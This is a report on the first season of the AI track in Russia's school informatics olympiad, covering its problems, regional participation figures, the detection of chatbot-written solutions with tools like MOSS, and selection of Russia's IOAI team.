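Problem C, on the cost of renting flats in Moscow and the surrounding region, is a complete machine-learning task. Students receive two files. The training set has 5,775 flats with their prices, for a model to learn from, and the test set has 5,776 flats without prices. Students submit a file with the identification number and predicted price of each test flat, and the organisers compare the predictions with the true prices. Testing on unseen flats matters because a model can do well on its training set by memorising it.

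The measure is root mean squared error, or RMSE. For n flats with true prices yᵢ and predicted prices ŷᵢ, it is

RMSE = √((1/n) × Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²).

A perfect set of predictions has an RMSE of zero. Because the formula squares each error, one very bad prediction raises the RMSE more than several slightly bad ones.

Most of the published solution is about cleaning the data, which the setters had damaged in several ways:

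- The training set has 1,606 different spellings of metro stations, because some entries include words such as "station" or "Moscow". Removing these words leaves 275.
- The test set describes types of flat in terms that never occur in the training set, some of them in English. The solution sorts them all into "new" and "old".
- More than a quarter of the floor areas are missing, but many of the missing values sit in another column as a block of text.
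- Some walking times to the metro look as if someone had confused minutes with hours. The solution divides times of 60 or more by 60 and multiplies those below 1 by 60.

The solution then trains a model with CatBoost, a free library that builds a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Training 3,000 trees took about five seconds on the solution writer's computer. The RMSE on the training set fell from 38.41, when the model could do little more than guess the average, to 7.95. On the test set it was 13.92, so the training error makes the model look much more accurate than it is on new data.

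The worked solutions do not include the scale for converting RMSE into points, so it is unclear whether an error of 13.92 earned full or partial marks, or how many points a student would have lost by skipping the cleaning.

#### Clusters and Martian records

Problem B asks students to divide unlabelled data into groups. The published solution plots the columns against each other, chooses the two that show visible groups, and applies k-means. This method assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, then moves the centres, and repeats both steps until the centres stop moving. With four groups, it scores 0.9435. The writer then noticed in the plot that one group extended into its neighbour and redrew the boundary by hand, which raised the score to 0.9814.

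In problem D, "The Martian Archivist", students must sort records of 16 numbers each into 25 classes. The training set has 50,000 records, but only 4,298 come with a single label. The rest are ambiguous, and most of the difficulty is in using them.

The baseline, a simple solution for others to beat, first averages the records that have a single label to find a centre for each class. It then gives every ambiguous record the class of the nearest centre and recalculates the centres from all 50,000 records. Finally, it assigns each of the 10,000 test records to the nearest new centre. Its accuracy is 0.7747, compared with about 0.04 for random guessing.

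The baseline does not use the lists of possible labels attached to the ambiguous records and considers all 25 classes for each one. If the true class is normally on the list, an obvious improvement is to consider only the listed classes, which could give better centres with little extra work. Finding such improvements is close to what people who work in machine learning do, and the first round does not test this skill.

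### How much of the track is machine learning

The table sorts the problems by the main skill needed to solve them, regardless of the story in the problem statement. "Data" covers data analysis, measures of a model's quality and machine learning. The points for grades 6 and 7 are based on the assumption that each of the five problems was worth 12.

| Paper | Mathematics and logic | Data | Programming |
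|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Invitational, Moscow, grades 4–5 | 4 problems, 48 points | 2 problems, 24 points | – |
| Invitational, Moscow, grades 6–7 | 3 problems, 36 points | 2 problems, 24 points | – |
| School, Moscow, grades 9–11 | 4 problems, 48 points | 2 problems, 24 points | 2 problems, 40 points |
| Municipal, Sverdlovsk, grades 9–11 | 3 problems | 2 problems | 2 problems |
| Regional, first round | 6 problems, 300 points | 1 problem, 50 points | 1 problem, 50 points |
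| Regional, second round | – | 4 problems | – |

Some of these classifications are debatable, especially in the first regional round. The table counts the neural network without its non-linear steps and the rectangle classifier as mathematics, and the separating circle as programming. Counting all three as machine learning would raise its share of that round from 50 to 200 of the 400 points. Students could still solve most of these problems with school mathematics and some programming. At the school stage in Moscow, the two data problems made up 21 per cent of the points, and neither involved training a model.

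There is a case for setting so much mathematics, because vectors, probability and finding a minimum are the foundations of machine learning. Problems about them are also easy to mark and need no special software, and schools had had little time to teach anything else. But the early rounds mostly reward students who are already good at olympiad mathematics. A student who had taught herself to clean data and train models, but was slow at number puzzles, could have been eliminated before reaching a problem that suited her.

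The regional stage was a more even test. If the second round was also worth 400 points, data problems made up at least 56 per cent of the regional total, or 75 per cent on a broader count. In that case, a strong mathematician could have done very well in January's first round and still missed the final for lack of practice with data.

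## The first season in Sverdlovsk and St Petersburg

In Sverdlovsk region, 32,079 students entered informatics at the school stage in autumn 2025, but only 266 took part in the regional stage that winter. Golden Section, the foundation that runs the olympiad for the region's education ministry, publishes figures for every subject and stage, and those for 2025/26 are in the digest by Антонова and Зимина. *Итоги проведения всероссийской олимпиады школьников в Свердловской области в 2024/25 учебном году* (Антонова and Зимина, 2025), which covers the year before the split, records 22,494 entries in informatics at the school stage.

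The table includes technology because robotics and information security belonged to it until 2025.

| Stage | Informatics, 2024/25 | Informatics, 2025/26 | Technology, 2024/25 | Technology, 2025/26 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| School | 22,494 | 32,079 | 21,944 | 26,634 |
| Municipal | 3,035 | 2,515 | 2,780 | 2,421 |
| Regional | 208 | 266 | 143 | 96 |
| Final | 19 | 38 | 5 | 1 |
| Diplomas at the final | 7 | 18 | 2 | 0 |

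### Where the extra entrants came from

School-stage entries in informatics rose by 43 per cent. Антонова and Зимина attribute this to the division into four tracks, which they say attracted more students. The timing fits, but entries had already risen by 20 per cent the year before, without any new tracks, and another rise of that size would have brought the total to about 27,000. Entries in the other five subjects on the Sirius platform grew by 13 per cent in 2025/26, and at that rate informatics would have reached about 25,300. On these comparisons, the division might account for 5,000 to 7,000 of the 9,585 additional entries.

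Some of the extra entrants were not new to the olympiad, because they moved from technology to informatics along with robotics and information security. But this transfer could explain the whole increase of 9,585 only if technology's two remaining tracks had grown from about 12,400 entrants to 26,634 in a year, which is very unlikely. Entries in the two subjects together also rose by 14,275, or 32 per cent, and students moving between them cannot have caused that.

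Entry rules can also change the totals a great deal. In 2023/24 Sverdlovsk let pupils enter several technology tracks and dropped the practical round and the project from the school stage. The next year it limited pupils to one track and brought back the practical round, and entries fell by a third. In informatics, the ministry's letter on the one-track rule is dated the day the school stage opened in Sverdlovsk. If some schools missed the letter and let pupils enter two tracks, the total may include a few pupils twice.

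Neither digest gives figures by track, which would settle most of this. Comparing robotics and information security before and after the move would show how many students came with them. Comparing programming in 2025/26 with the whole of informatics the year before would show whether the students in the AI track were new or had moved from programming. If programming lost about as many students as AI gained, the AI students mostly came from programming.

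The region should be able to produce such figures, at least for the municipal stage. In a memo, it told organisers of the AI contest to enter students in the regional database beforehand and check that the database assigned them to the AI track.

### Fewer municipal entrants and far fewer zeros

More students entered the school stage, but the number at the municipal stage fell by 17 per cent. For every 100 entrants at the school stage, there were about 13 at the municipal stage in 2024/25 and eight in 2025/26.

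The share of municipal informatics papers that scored zero fell from half in 2024/25 to 12 per cent a year later. Антонова and Зимина suggest that the division into tracks may be the reason. This is plausible, because a student who cannot write a working program might still earn points for a robotics theory question or a probability problem in the AI track.

Stricter selection is another possible reason. In their digest for 2024/25, Антонова and Зимина blamed the zeros on the low entry scores that the foundation behind Sirius had recommended, which let in many unprepared students. Higher entry scores would have reduced both the number of entrants and the share of zeros. They would probably not have been enough on their own, because even if the organisers had kept out 520 students who would have scored zero, about 40 per cent of the remaining papers would still have been zeros. The larger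 school stage may also have produced stronger candidates.

Mathematics is a useful comparison because it has no tracks. At the municipal stage, its share of zeros fell from 69 to 59 per cent, a much smaller improvement than in informatics. At the school stage, the two subjects improved almost equally. Both started at 34 per cent, and the share fell to 22 per cent in mathematics and 23 per cent in informatics. The tracks may therefore have made a difference at the municipal stage, but there is little reason to credit them with the improvement at the school stage.

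It is also unclear whether programmers did better, but the share of them who scored zero probably fell too. If half of them had still scored zero and nobody in the other three tracks had, programming would have had only about 600 of the 2,515 entrants, which seems too few for the oldest and best-known of the four contests.

### The regional stage and the final

The evidence that students moved from technology to informatics is much stronger at the regional stage. Informatics gained 58 participants, while technology lost 47. Together the two subjects grew by 3 per cent, from 351 to 362, while participation in all other subjects combined fell by 5 per cent. Most of the growth in informatics could be students who would previously have competed in technology.

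These numbers are also a poor measure of interest, because the region sets the entry scores, which determine how many students it invites. It invited 302 in informatics, up from 221. Of these, 36 did not come, compared with 13 the year before. Across all subjects, the reasons for staying away included illness, bad weather, clashes with university contests and bus timetables. Some students came but left within half an hour, saying their schools had made them take part.

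The regional participants in informatics came from 17 municipalities, the same number as the year before. Of the 266 participants, 38 worked on problems set for an older grade, more than in all the region's other subjects combined.

The number of Sverdlovsk students who qualified for the informatics final on points rose from 17 to 37. The transfer of tracks from technology to informatics explains little of this growth, since at most four of the region's technology finalists in 2025 were in those tracks.

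A more likely reason is that the ministry offered more places. The share of regional participants in informatics who qualified on points rose from 8% in 2025 to 14% in 2026. The ministry sets the pass marks, so the number of qualifiers can double even if the students are no better. However, the share of Sverdlovsk's informatics finalists who won diplomas rose by about ten percentage points, so the region's extra finalists were not weak.

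The region's informatics results also masked a decline in all other subjects combined, where its entries in the finals fell from 116 to 103 and its diplomas from 52 to 45.

### What went wrong for the organisers

Many of the complaints in the 2025/26 digest concern Sirius. According to Антонова and Зимина, the region learned of a new procedure for the six Sirius subjects at a webinar on 11 September, after regional and local authorities had approved their own rules. Sirius sent no official letter, and later information came through a group chat for regional coordinators.

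Under the new procedure, every school had to register an account on the platform to get entry codes for its students. Schools reported technical faults daily, and the region passed their questions on to Sirius. Replies took six days or more, and Sirius did not confirm that it had fixed the faults. The compilers write that the delays prevented some students from taking part, but do not estimate how many.

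Informatics had more problems. Sirius published the technical requirements less than a week before the contest, which left schools little time to prepare their computers. After it annulled some students' results, it gave such perfunctory replies to their appeals that parents complained to the regional education ministry. It also published results late, which delayed the entry scores for the municipal stage and left students less time to prepare for it.

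The new tracks cannot have caused all of these problems, because in 2024/25 Sirius had also missed its deadlines and supplied several times fewer entry codes than the region needed. The four informatics contests added work to a system that was already struggling.

#### Municipalities without entrants

Thirteen of the region's 73 municipalities had no informatics entrants at the municipal stage, up from six the year before. Only three had none at the school stage, so in at least ten municipalities students entered the school stage but none went on to the municipal stage.

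The digest gives no reason for this. Perhaps nobody in small places reached the entry score. Equipment may also have been an obstacle in the AI track, because the municipal contest ran entirely online and each site had to prepare Windows computers with internet access. But the machines on the region's equipment list are modest, so finding someone to set them up may have been harder than finding the computers.

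During the municipal stage, Golden Section ran webinars to help local juries mark the unfamiliar AI, robotics and information security tracks. The informatics sessions drew 73 connections, more than those for any other subject except English. Across all subjects, however, some jury members had not heard about the webinars, and others had not yet seen the problems or the marking criteria.

#### No preparation for AI finalists

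Before the finals, Golden Section ran 27 short courses called preparation schools. Programming, robotics and information security each had one, but the AI track did not. The programming course lasted 70 hours. Антонова and Зимина explain that the AI track was new, so the region had no experience of such a course, no archive of past problems and no teaching materials. Finalists could instead consult members of the regional jury.

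The explanation is only partly convincing. Nobody had seen an AI final, so a course could not have copied its format. But by February the region had the problems from three stages of that season, including the regional stage. The regional problems came from the same central commission as the final's. A short course on cleaning data and improving a simple model would have been possible. The more likely difficulty was finding someone to teach it.

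#### Finalists who left

Sverdlovsk lost ten of its invited finalists in 2026 because they moved to other regions or declined their invitations. Seven of the ten had qualified through diplomas at the previous year's final, and they made up a quarter of the region's 28 students in that group. The region lost only three of the 116 who qualified on points. The digest does not specify which of the seven moved and which declined. Still, it would make sense for a Moscow school looking for future winners to start with students who already have a diploma.

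Informatics lost one student at most, so such moves had little effect on the region's first AI team. But they are an old grievance. At a national meeting on the olympiad in Yekaterinburg in October 2024, participants discussed the movement of regional diploma holders between regions. Антонова and Зимина recorded one proposal, that the federal government top up finalists' prize money to match the most generous region's. This would remove one reason to move, but students could still move for better teaching.

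### St Petersburg

ITMO hosted 685 students in the four informatics tracks at St Petersburg's regional stage, more than two and a half times as many as took part in Sverdlovsk. The gap varies widely by subject. St Petersburg had 150 participants in physics and 235 in ecology, compared with 113 and 64 in Sverdlovsk. A larger regional stage may reflect lower entry scores as well as more strong students.

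ITMO gave only the total for informatics, without dividing it by track or comparing it with the previous year, so it is unclear how many students in St Petersburg chose AI or whether the new tracks increased participation there. Double counting is unlikely to have inflated the total much, because students could not enter two tracks and the contests overlapped. The first AI round took place on 17 January, when Moscow's regional robotics contest was also running.

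The main difference from Sverdlovsk was that students in St Petersburg who wanted to try the AI track could get help preparing from ITMO, a university already involved in the olympiad. ITMO offers classes and summer and winter schools for the olympiad, including in AI. The teachers include former contest winners who now study at the university. ITMO's information security faculty also held a two-day camp on programming topics such as data structures, and its student hacking team wrote practical tasks for the municipal stage.

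Stankevich, the ITMO dean who heads the central commission, oversaw the regional problems with Artur Ignatiev, who works at a research centre for AI in industry. ITMO also hosted the contest, and its admissions office says openly that it hopes the work will attract better applicants. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a field with few specialists, and there is no evidence that anyone misused them here. But participants at the Yekaterinburg meeting had already raised the issue of conflicts of interest in the olympiad, and proposed that jury members tell the organisers if they also coach contestants.

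### One school in Novosibirsk

The best available breakdown by track comes from a single school, the Engineering Lyceum of Novosibirsk State Technical University, which published its school-stage results for all four tracks. The lists contain 146 pupils, none of whom appears in more than one track.

| Track | Entrants | Share of entrants | In grades 9–11 | School-stage diplomas |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
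| Programming | 81 | 55% | 52 | 20 |
| Information security | 30 | 21% | 12 | 10 |
| Robotics | 23 | 16% | 10 | 4 |
| Artificial intelligence | 12 | 8% | 7 | 2 |

Even at a school that specialises in engineering, AI was the smallest track, and programming had nearly seven times as many entrants. Programming was the safer choice in the first year, which may explain the gap, but pupils may also have simply preferred the contest they knew. Four of the 12 AI entrants scored more than half marks, so not all of them were beginners.

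More than a third of the entrants were in robotics or information security. If Sverdlovsk's students had chosen tracks in the same proportions, about 2,600 would have entered the AI track. Programming and AI together would have had about 20,400 entrants, fewer than informatics had before the split, and all the growth would have come from the two tracks that used to belong to technology. An engineering school probably has an unusually high share of robotics students, so Sverdlovsk's proportions may have been quite different.

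## Finding solutions written by AI

After the municipal stage in Sverdlovsk, the organisers disqualified 37 students for copying or for using AI, 12 of them in the AI track. Антонова and Зимина explain that the examiners could compare programs from all over the region because students had submitted their solutions online. However, showing that a chatbot wrote a program is much harder than finding two programs that match.

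### The rules at each stage

The rules on AI varied by stage and region. At the school stage, students could take the informatics contest outside school at any time between 8:00 and 22:00 on the contest day, unless their school had its own timetable. Sirius's general instructions list a charged device, a pen and scrap paper as things students need, but do not mention AI. Sirius's separate requirements for informatics may have banned AI, but a ban would have been hard to enforce in students' homes.

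Sverdlovsk explicitly banned AI at the municipal stage, on penalty of disqualification. Under the guide for participants in the AI track, copying carried the same penalty for both students, regardless of who submitted first. This is hard on a student whose work someone copied without permission, but it means examiners don't have to work out who copied whom.

Vologda region, north of Moscow, had no such clause. Its municipal requirements barred students from every website except the testing system and other approved sites, which ruled out online chatbots without naming them. But they only recommended that schools block all other sites. They also recommended a backup connection, such as a mobile phone, and a school that blocked sites only on its own network might have lost the block when it switched to the phone. The requirements do not mention any check for similar programs.

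The education ministry explained in July 2026 that the national rules banned communication devices from contest rooms at the regional stage and the final, but not at the two earlier stages. Any ban on phones at the municipal stage therefore had to come from the regions. It is unclear whether the informatics requirements for the regional stage and the final also mentioned generative AI. A ban on phones and the internet prevents students from using online chatbots, but they can still run a small AI model on an offline computer.

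The Open Olympiad, a separate contest in informatics, had a more precise rule. For its final on 6 and 7 March 2026, *Rules of the final stage* banned AI, language models and any software that itself generates solution code. This wording also covers code editors that can write whole lines for the user, which a student might not think of as AI. The organisers also banned phones, watches, flash drives and headphones, even if the headphones were unplugged. Contestants could not bring their own keyboards, though Vologda allowed non-programmable ones. Such rules are easier to enforce at a final limited to students who qualified than in schools across a whole region.

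### What a student could get from a chatbot

By the time of the municipal stage, AI models could solve much harder problems than the ones these students faced. In August 2025, OpenAI announced a gold-medal score in the online AI division of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the leading contest for school programmers. Its system had the same five-hour limit and 50 submissions per problem as the human contestants, and only five of the 330 contestants scored higher.

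OpenAI had not released that system, but students soon had access to a comparable one. On 1 December 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.2-Speciale and reported a score of 492 out of 600 on the same IOI problems, also enough for gold. Sverdlovsk's municipal AI contest took place between 8 and 11 December. The model was far too large to run on a school computer, so students would have needed an internet connection to use it.

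Models released in 2026 are even stronger, so an unsupervised student could expect a chatbot to write correct programs for most municipal problems, and probably for the data problems too if it accepted files. The student would only need to copy the problem into the chatbot and submit its answer. A high score from an unsupervised contest is therefore now weak evidence that a student can program.

### Annulled results at the school stage

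Sirius annulled some Sverdlovsk students' informatics results at the school stage, which led the parents to complain about how it handled appeals. Антонова and Зимина do not say how many students lost their results, or why. The reason may have been AI use, since students could work at home, or something else, such as copying. Sirius had also warned students that if they swapped entry codes, it would be impossible to tell whose results were whose.

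The students had no suitable way to contest such a decision. Under Sirius's procedure for disputed results, a student first took a question to the school organiser. If the system had rejected an answer that was correct in substance, the school had three days to pass the question to the regional coordinator. A regional commission then had two days to consider it and could refer it to Sirius, where the problem setters had two more days. If they found grounds to change the score, Sirius rechecked every contestant's answers.

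This procedure works for a student whose correct answer received no points, but it has no step for a student accused of cheating, who needs to know the evidence and be able to respond to it. The region recorded only four informatics appeals at the school stage, all unsuccessful, compared with 223 in English. The informatics figure may leave out complaints that students or parents sent directly to Sirius.

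### The municipal recheck

The region's recheck of the municipal stage covered informatics and biology. In biology, examiners re-marked 107 papers by hand and found that 55 per cent had received too many points. In informatics, the testing system had already scored the solutions, so the regional commission looked for cheating instead. It checked all the papers in programming and AI, but not those in robotics or information security.

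The commission first used software to look for similar programs, then examined some papers more closely.

| Track | Software | Papers the commission examined further | Students disqualified |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Programming | MOSS | 150 points or more | 25 |
| Artificial intelligence | Yandex.Contest's similarity service | 400 points or more, or suspicious repeated submissions | 12 |

MOSS is a free program that compares source code. Yandex.Contest, the testing system the students used, has a similarity service that looks for blocks of code with a similar structure in two programs. It rates how alike the blocks are and how alike the programs are overall.

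The high thresholds made sense because students with high scores were the most likely to reach the regional stage. If each of the seven AI problems was worth 100 points, as in Vologda, a student needed the equivalent of four full solutions to reach 400. A student who used a chatbot for only one problem could have scored below 400 and faced only the similarity check.

In the AI track, the commission also looked at students who had submitted many solutions without scoring any points, or who had repeatedly run programs on the sample cases in the problem statement. Such a record might come from a student pasting in one chatbot answer after another, but it might also come from an honest beginner, especially as the guide allowed up to 20 submissions and encouraged students to send in everything they had written.

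The 37 disqualified students were 1.5 per cent of the 2,515 who took part in informatics at the municipal stage, but that total includes two tracks that the commission did not check. If students had chosen tracks in the same proportions as at the Novosibirsk lyceum, about 1,400 would have been in programming and 200 in AI, giving disqualification rates of about 2 per cent and 6 per cent. These estimates are rough, and the two tracks had different checks.

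The figures cannot show how common AI use was. Антонова and Зимина combine copying and AI use in a single count, and they do not report how many suspicious papers the commission cleared. Students filed 15 appeals in informatics at the municipal stage and won three, but it is unclear whether disqualified students filed any of them.

Some cheating probably went unnoticed. Антонова and Зимина report many violations at the municipal stage across all subjects, including copying by students. Some organisers had no public observers, or did not brief students and invigilators on the rules. In a survey in May and June 2026, coordinators from 52 municipalities also reported problems with academic honesty and called for closer supervision.

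### How MOSS compares programs

Alex Aiken, an American computer scientist, developed MOSS (Measure Of Software Similarity) in 1994. He published its method, winnowing, with Saul Schleimer and Daniel Wilkerson in 2003. The program has to find shared passages in a large set of files without comparing every line with every other line, and it should still find them when someone renames the variables.

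MOSS first removes details that are easy to change, such as spaces and variable names. It cuts the remaining text into overlapping fragments of equal length and turns each fragment into a number, called a hash. The same fragment always gives the same hash. MOSS then keeps only some of the hashes, which serve as the program's fingerprint, and looks for other programs that share them.

Suppose one student writes `cost = cost + price * n` and another writes `s = s + p * k - d`. Replacing every variable name with `v` and removing the spaces gives `v=v+v*v` and `v=v+v*v-v`. The first line has five three-character fragments, and the second has the same five plus two more.

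For a simple hash, let `v` be 1, `=` be 2, `+` be 3, `*` be 4 and `-` be 5. Each fragment then becomes a three-digit number, and its hash is the remainder when that number is divided by 29.

| Fragment | Number | Hash | First program | Second program |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| `v=v` | 121 | 5 | yes | yes |
| `=v+` | 213 | 10 | yes | yes |
| `v+v` | 131 | 15 | yes | yes |
| `+v*` | 314 | 24 | yes | yes |
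| `v*v` | 141 | 25 | yes | yes |
| `*v-` | 415 | 9 | no | yes |
| `v-v` | 151 | 6 | no | yes |

To choose the fingerprint, MOSS slides a window along the hashes and keeps the smallest hash in each window. With a window of three, the first program has the windows (5, 10, 15), (10, 15, 24) and (15, 24, 25), so its fingerprint is 5, 10, 15. The second program has the same windows and two more, (24, 25, 9) and (25, 9, 6), which add 9 and 6 to its fingerprint. All three hashes in the first fingerprint appear in the second, so MOSS would report a match.

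The windows guarantee that MOSS finds every shared passage of at least w + k − 1 characters, where k is the number of characters in a fragment and w is the number of hashes in a window. In this example, the minimum is five characters. In practice, MOSS uses longer fragments, so that very short matches do not count, and much larger hashes, so that different fragments rarely get the same one.

A match shows only that two programs share code. These two students could easily have written their lines independently, because this is an obvious way to add up a bill. An examiner still has to read the programs and decide whether the resemblance is suspicious.

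### Matches between distant towns

The Sverdlovsk commission also considered where the matching programs came from. Two similar programs from the same school suggested copying, but when they came from different parts of the region, the commission often took this as a sign that both students had used the same AI service. Антонова and Зимина explain that such services produce a limited number of solutions to a given problem, so students who have never met can submit nearly identical code.

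Matching programs from students in distant towns are a reasonable clue that AI wrote them, especially if they share something odd, such as an unnecessary function or the same unusual mistake. But the contest started at the same time across the region, so the students may have shared code through a messaging app. They may also have learned the same method from an online course. Copying would still break the rules, but students who used the same textbook method would have done nothing wrong.

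Short solutions are the most likely to match by chance. For example, many good students would write something close to the three-line solution to Moscow's decision-tree problem. The risk of a false match also grows with the number of comparisons. A set of 1,000 programs contains 499,500 pairs, so even if only one pair in 100,000 looked suspicious by accident, the commission would have about five false matches to sort out.

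The method can also miss students who used AI. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, and a student can ask it for another approach or a different programming language. MOSS still detects copies with renamed variables, but it usually misses solutions that use a different algorithm. If only one student in the region used a particular chatbot's solution, there may be no second copy.

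MOSS can even miss a solution because too many students used it. By default, it ignores passages that appear in more than ten programs, since these are usually code a teacher gave the whole class. If a chatbot had given the same program to 20 students, MOSS could have left it out of the results unless the commission had changed this setting.

Some problems in the AI track left no code to compare. The answer to the matrix problem in Sverdlovsk's municipal paper is a table of nine numbers. Every student who solves it correctly gets the same table, and a correct answer from a chatbot would look no different. The commission could compare code only where students had submitted a program, so its check was probably weaker in the AI track than in programming.

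A short conversation with the student would be a useful further test. A student who wrote a program should be able to explain it and change it to solve a slightly different problem, although nerves could make an honest student do badly. Антонова and Зимина do not mention any interviews before the disqualifications.

### Heavier penalties from September 2026

In the first season, a student who broke the national rules was disqualified only from the subject concerned, so someone disqualified in informatics could still compete in mathematics. Russia's Ministry of Education changed this in September 2026, and a student removed for a violation now cannot compete in any subject for the rest of that year. The ministry also extended the ban on bringing in phones and other electronic devices to all four stages, except where a subject's requirements allow them, and permitted organisers to use technology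 to monitor contests.

The heavier penalty may not apply to cases like those in Sverdlovsk. In the draft the ministry explained in July, the clause covers students who are removed, and the jury does not mark their work. This describes students caught during the round, but the Sverdlovsk commission identified its 37 students after the round, when the testing system had already scored their solutions. If the penalty does cover them, an innocent student flagged by a mistaken match would lose a whole season in every subject.

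## The separate AI olympiad and the route to the international team

Russia's education ministry had already run a separate national AI contest for four seasons when it created the AI track in 2025. It has held this contest, the All-Russian AI Olympiad, every autumn since 2021 as part of a federal project on artificial intelligence, according to a ministry brochure (2024). Students in grades 8 to 11 could enter, and in 2024 every stage took place online.

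The ministry organises the contest with help from universities and partner organisations. In 2025, HSE University staff sat on the organising committee, the methodological committee and the jury (HSE University, *Registration for Russian Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence 2025 Now Open*, 2025). The contest gained international status the same year.

### The 2026 season

In 2026 the ministry admitted students from vocational colleges for the first time. The qualifying stage had six tasks. They included writing code, building a model that made accurate predictions and answering ten questions about a table of data, according to *Школьники и студенты могут присоединиться к олимпиаде по ИИ до 6 октября* (2026), a notice in the teachers' newspaper Учительская газета.

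More than 68,000 people applied, and 3,540 of them, from 29 countries, reached the main stage, according to Учительская газета's report on the qualifying stage, *Космические задачи и 100 баллов ЕГЭ* (2026). About 9 per cent of the college applicants got through, compared with about 5 per cent of the school students. The organisers may have set aside places for colleges, or a smaller share of college applicants may have dropped out before competing.

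At the opening of the final, the education minister, Sergey Kravtsov, said that over 67,000 school students had registered but just over 36,000 had taken part in the qualifying stage. A deputy prime minister, Dmitry Chernyshenko, said that fewer than one in a thousand of the nearly 70,000 entrants had reached the final. Among those who took part in the qualifying stage, the share was closer to one in 600.

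The final took place in Moscow in November. Russia's Ministry of Education reported 60 finalists, while the newspaper Moskovskaya Pravda reported 51 from Russia and 10 from abroad, a total of 61. They came from 18 Russian regions and from Kazakhstan, Armenia, Belarus and Cyprus. Only two were girls, one of whom won a diploma. Contestants worked alone in two six-hour rounds, and the season's theme was AI for the space industry. Russian students won 11 medals, three as winners and eight as prize-winners. The overall winner, an eleventh-grader from Penza region, also won a trip to the Baikonur cosmodrome.

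### Two national contests in one subject

The ministry organises both contests, but they differ in most other ways.

| | AI track of the state olympiad | All-Russian AI Olympiad |
|---|---|---|
| First season | 2025/26 | 2021 |
| Entrants | School students from grade 5 | Students in grades 8–11 and at colleges, from Russia and abroad |
| Rounds | School, municipal, regional, final | Qualifying, main, final |
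| Length of season | September to spring | September to November |
| Finalists in 2026 | About 310, if the four tracks were equal in size | 60 |
| Main reward | University admission without entrance exams | 100 points in the informatics exam |

The separate AI olympiad tests machine learning earlier than the national olympiad's AI track. Contestants had to build a predictive model in the qualifying stage, so the separate olympiad better suits someone who is good with data but slow at olympiad mathematics.

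Its reward of full marks in informatics is valuable but weaker, because the applicant must still compete on the other exams. Central University's *Критерии отбора команд для участия в Международной олимпиаде по искусственному интеллекту (IOAI)*, the criteria for choosing Russia's international team, class the contest with those on the science ministry's approved list, so a university can also ask for a good exam mark to back up the diploma.

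The newer AI track also offers many more diplomas. The separate olympiad gave 11 to Russian students in 2026, while the AI track could give about 140. Each AI track diploma is worth more to a student applying to university.

The ministry's rule limiting students to one track applies only within the state olympiad, so a student in the programming track can still show ability in AI by entering the separate AI olympiad in the autumn.

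The ministry has not explained why it needs both the All-Russian AI Olympiad and the AI track. At the November final, Kravtsov called the AI Olympiad a landmark project for the country's technological development but did not mention the track. One possible reason for keeping both is administrative. The AI Olympiad, the older contest, belongs to a federal AI project with its own aims and partners, while the track is part of a permanent system that runs through schools. The AI Olympiad can also admit foreigners and college students without a change to the state olympiad's rules.

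### How Russia chose its IOAI team

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) is an annual contest for high school students. It was first held in Burgas, Bulgaria, in August 2024, with 41 teams from 32 countries and territories, according to its regulations (IOAI, 2025). Central University, a private university in Moscow, chooses and trains the Russian team together with the AI Alliance, an association of companies that includes the bank Sber, T-Bank and the social network VKontakte.

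Results in the new AI track counted towards selection in 2026. Under Central University's criteria, a place in the track's national final earned an invitation to the selection contest, and a diploma also earned points. The table gives the values for some of the contests on the list.

| Contest | Finalist | Prize-winner | Winner |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| State olympiad, AI track | Invitation | 10 | 20 |
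| State olympiad, programming track | Invitation | 10 | 20 |
| Previous IOAI | Invitation | 10 | 20 |
| Yandex Cup, machine-learning track | 5 points | 10 | 15 |
| All-Russian AI Olympiad | Invitation | 5 | 10 |

A win in the AI track thus counted twice as much as one in the older AI olympiad, even though the track was in its first season. A win in the programming track counted as much as one in the AI track, so strong programmers lost nothing here by staying in the track they knew. The list does not include robotics or information security.

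The points themselves mattered little. A candidate could score up to 800:

- up to 600 for results at the in-person selection
- up to 100 for olympiad results
- up to 100 for the coaches' recommendation, which took account of teamwork, English and independence, and could include an extra exam if the coaches suspected cheating.

Winning the AI track therefore contributed at most 2.5 per cent of the total points. The in-person selection had 12 problems, each worth 50 points if they were weighted equally, so a student who had not won the AI track could make up the difference by doing a little better on one problem. The invitation was more valuable than the points, although many other contests also offered one.

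Candidates' olympiad results counted towards selection for the 2026 team if the final had taken place between June 2025 and the selection. The state olympiad's spring final fell within this period, but the All-Russian AI Olympiad of November 2026 came too late, so its autumn 2025 results counted instead.

#### From 164 candidates to eight

Invited students first had to pass a three-day online qualifying round. The best went on to a May training camp on Sber's corporate campus, which was also the Russian site of the Northern Eurasia Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, one of IOAI's regional contests. Central University, the AI Alliance and the Russian team's head coach, Alexander Gushchin, helped to found that contest. Foreign students could take part online, according to Central University's *Northern Eurasia Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence 2026*.

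The camp brought together 60 students from 23 Russian cities. They spent more than 30 hours in contest rounds and heard 13 lectures, according to AI Alliance's *The Russian National Team for the International AI Olympiad (IOAI 2026)* (2026). The Alliance also reported 164 candidates from 17 countries in the preliminary rounds. That figure includes foreigners, who were not competing for places on the Russian team, so it is unclear how many Russians tried for the 60 places.

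On 12 May the organisers announced the team's eight members. Two came from St Petersburg, two from the same lyceum in Novosibirsk, and one each from Moscow, Izhevsk, Volgograd and the lyceum at Sirius. Moscow had only one member, although it supplied 41 per cent of entries in the state olympiad's finals that spring.

It is also unclear whether any of the eight had competed in the AI track. The Alliance listed their earlier successes in the All-Russian AI Olympiad, two international contests and "other prestigious" olympiads, which it did not name. The rules let students in through the new track, but the team might have been the same without it.

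### Seven golds in Astana

The team then trained for two months before IOAI 2026, held in Astana, Kazakhstan, in early August. It won seven gold medals and one bronze, according to AI Alliance's *For the third consecutive year…* (2026). Artem Gorokhov, a tenth-grader from St Petersburg, had the highest individual score in the contest.

There were two six-hour rounds, each with three problems. In the first, contestants worked with audio, controlled robots in a virtual environment and searched for words by meaning. In the second, they had to make subtle changes to the input of an image-recognition model so that it gave wrong results, write a program that detects text produced by large language models, and generate versions of the olympiad's logo. These tasks require modern neural networks. The data problems at the AI track's regional stage, such as predicting rents from a table, cover only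 part of what an IOAI contestant needs.

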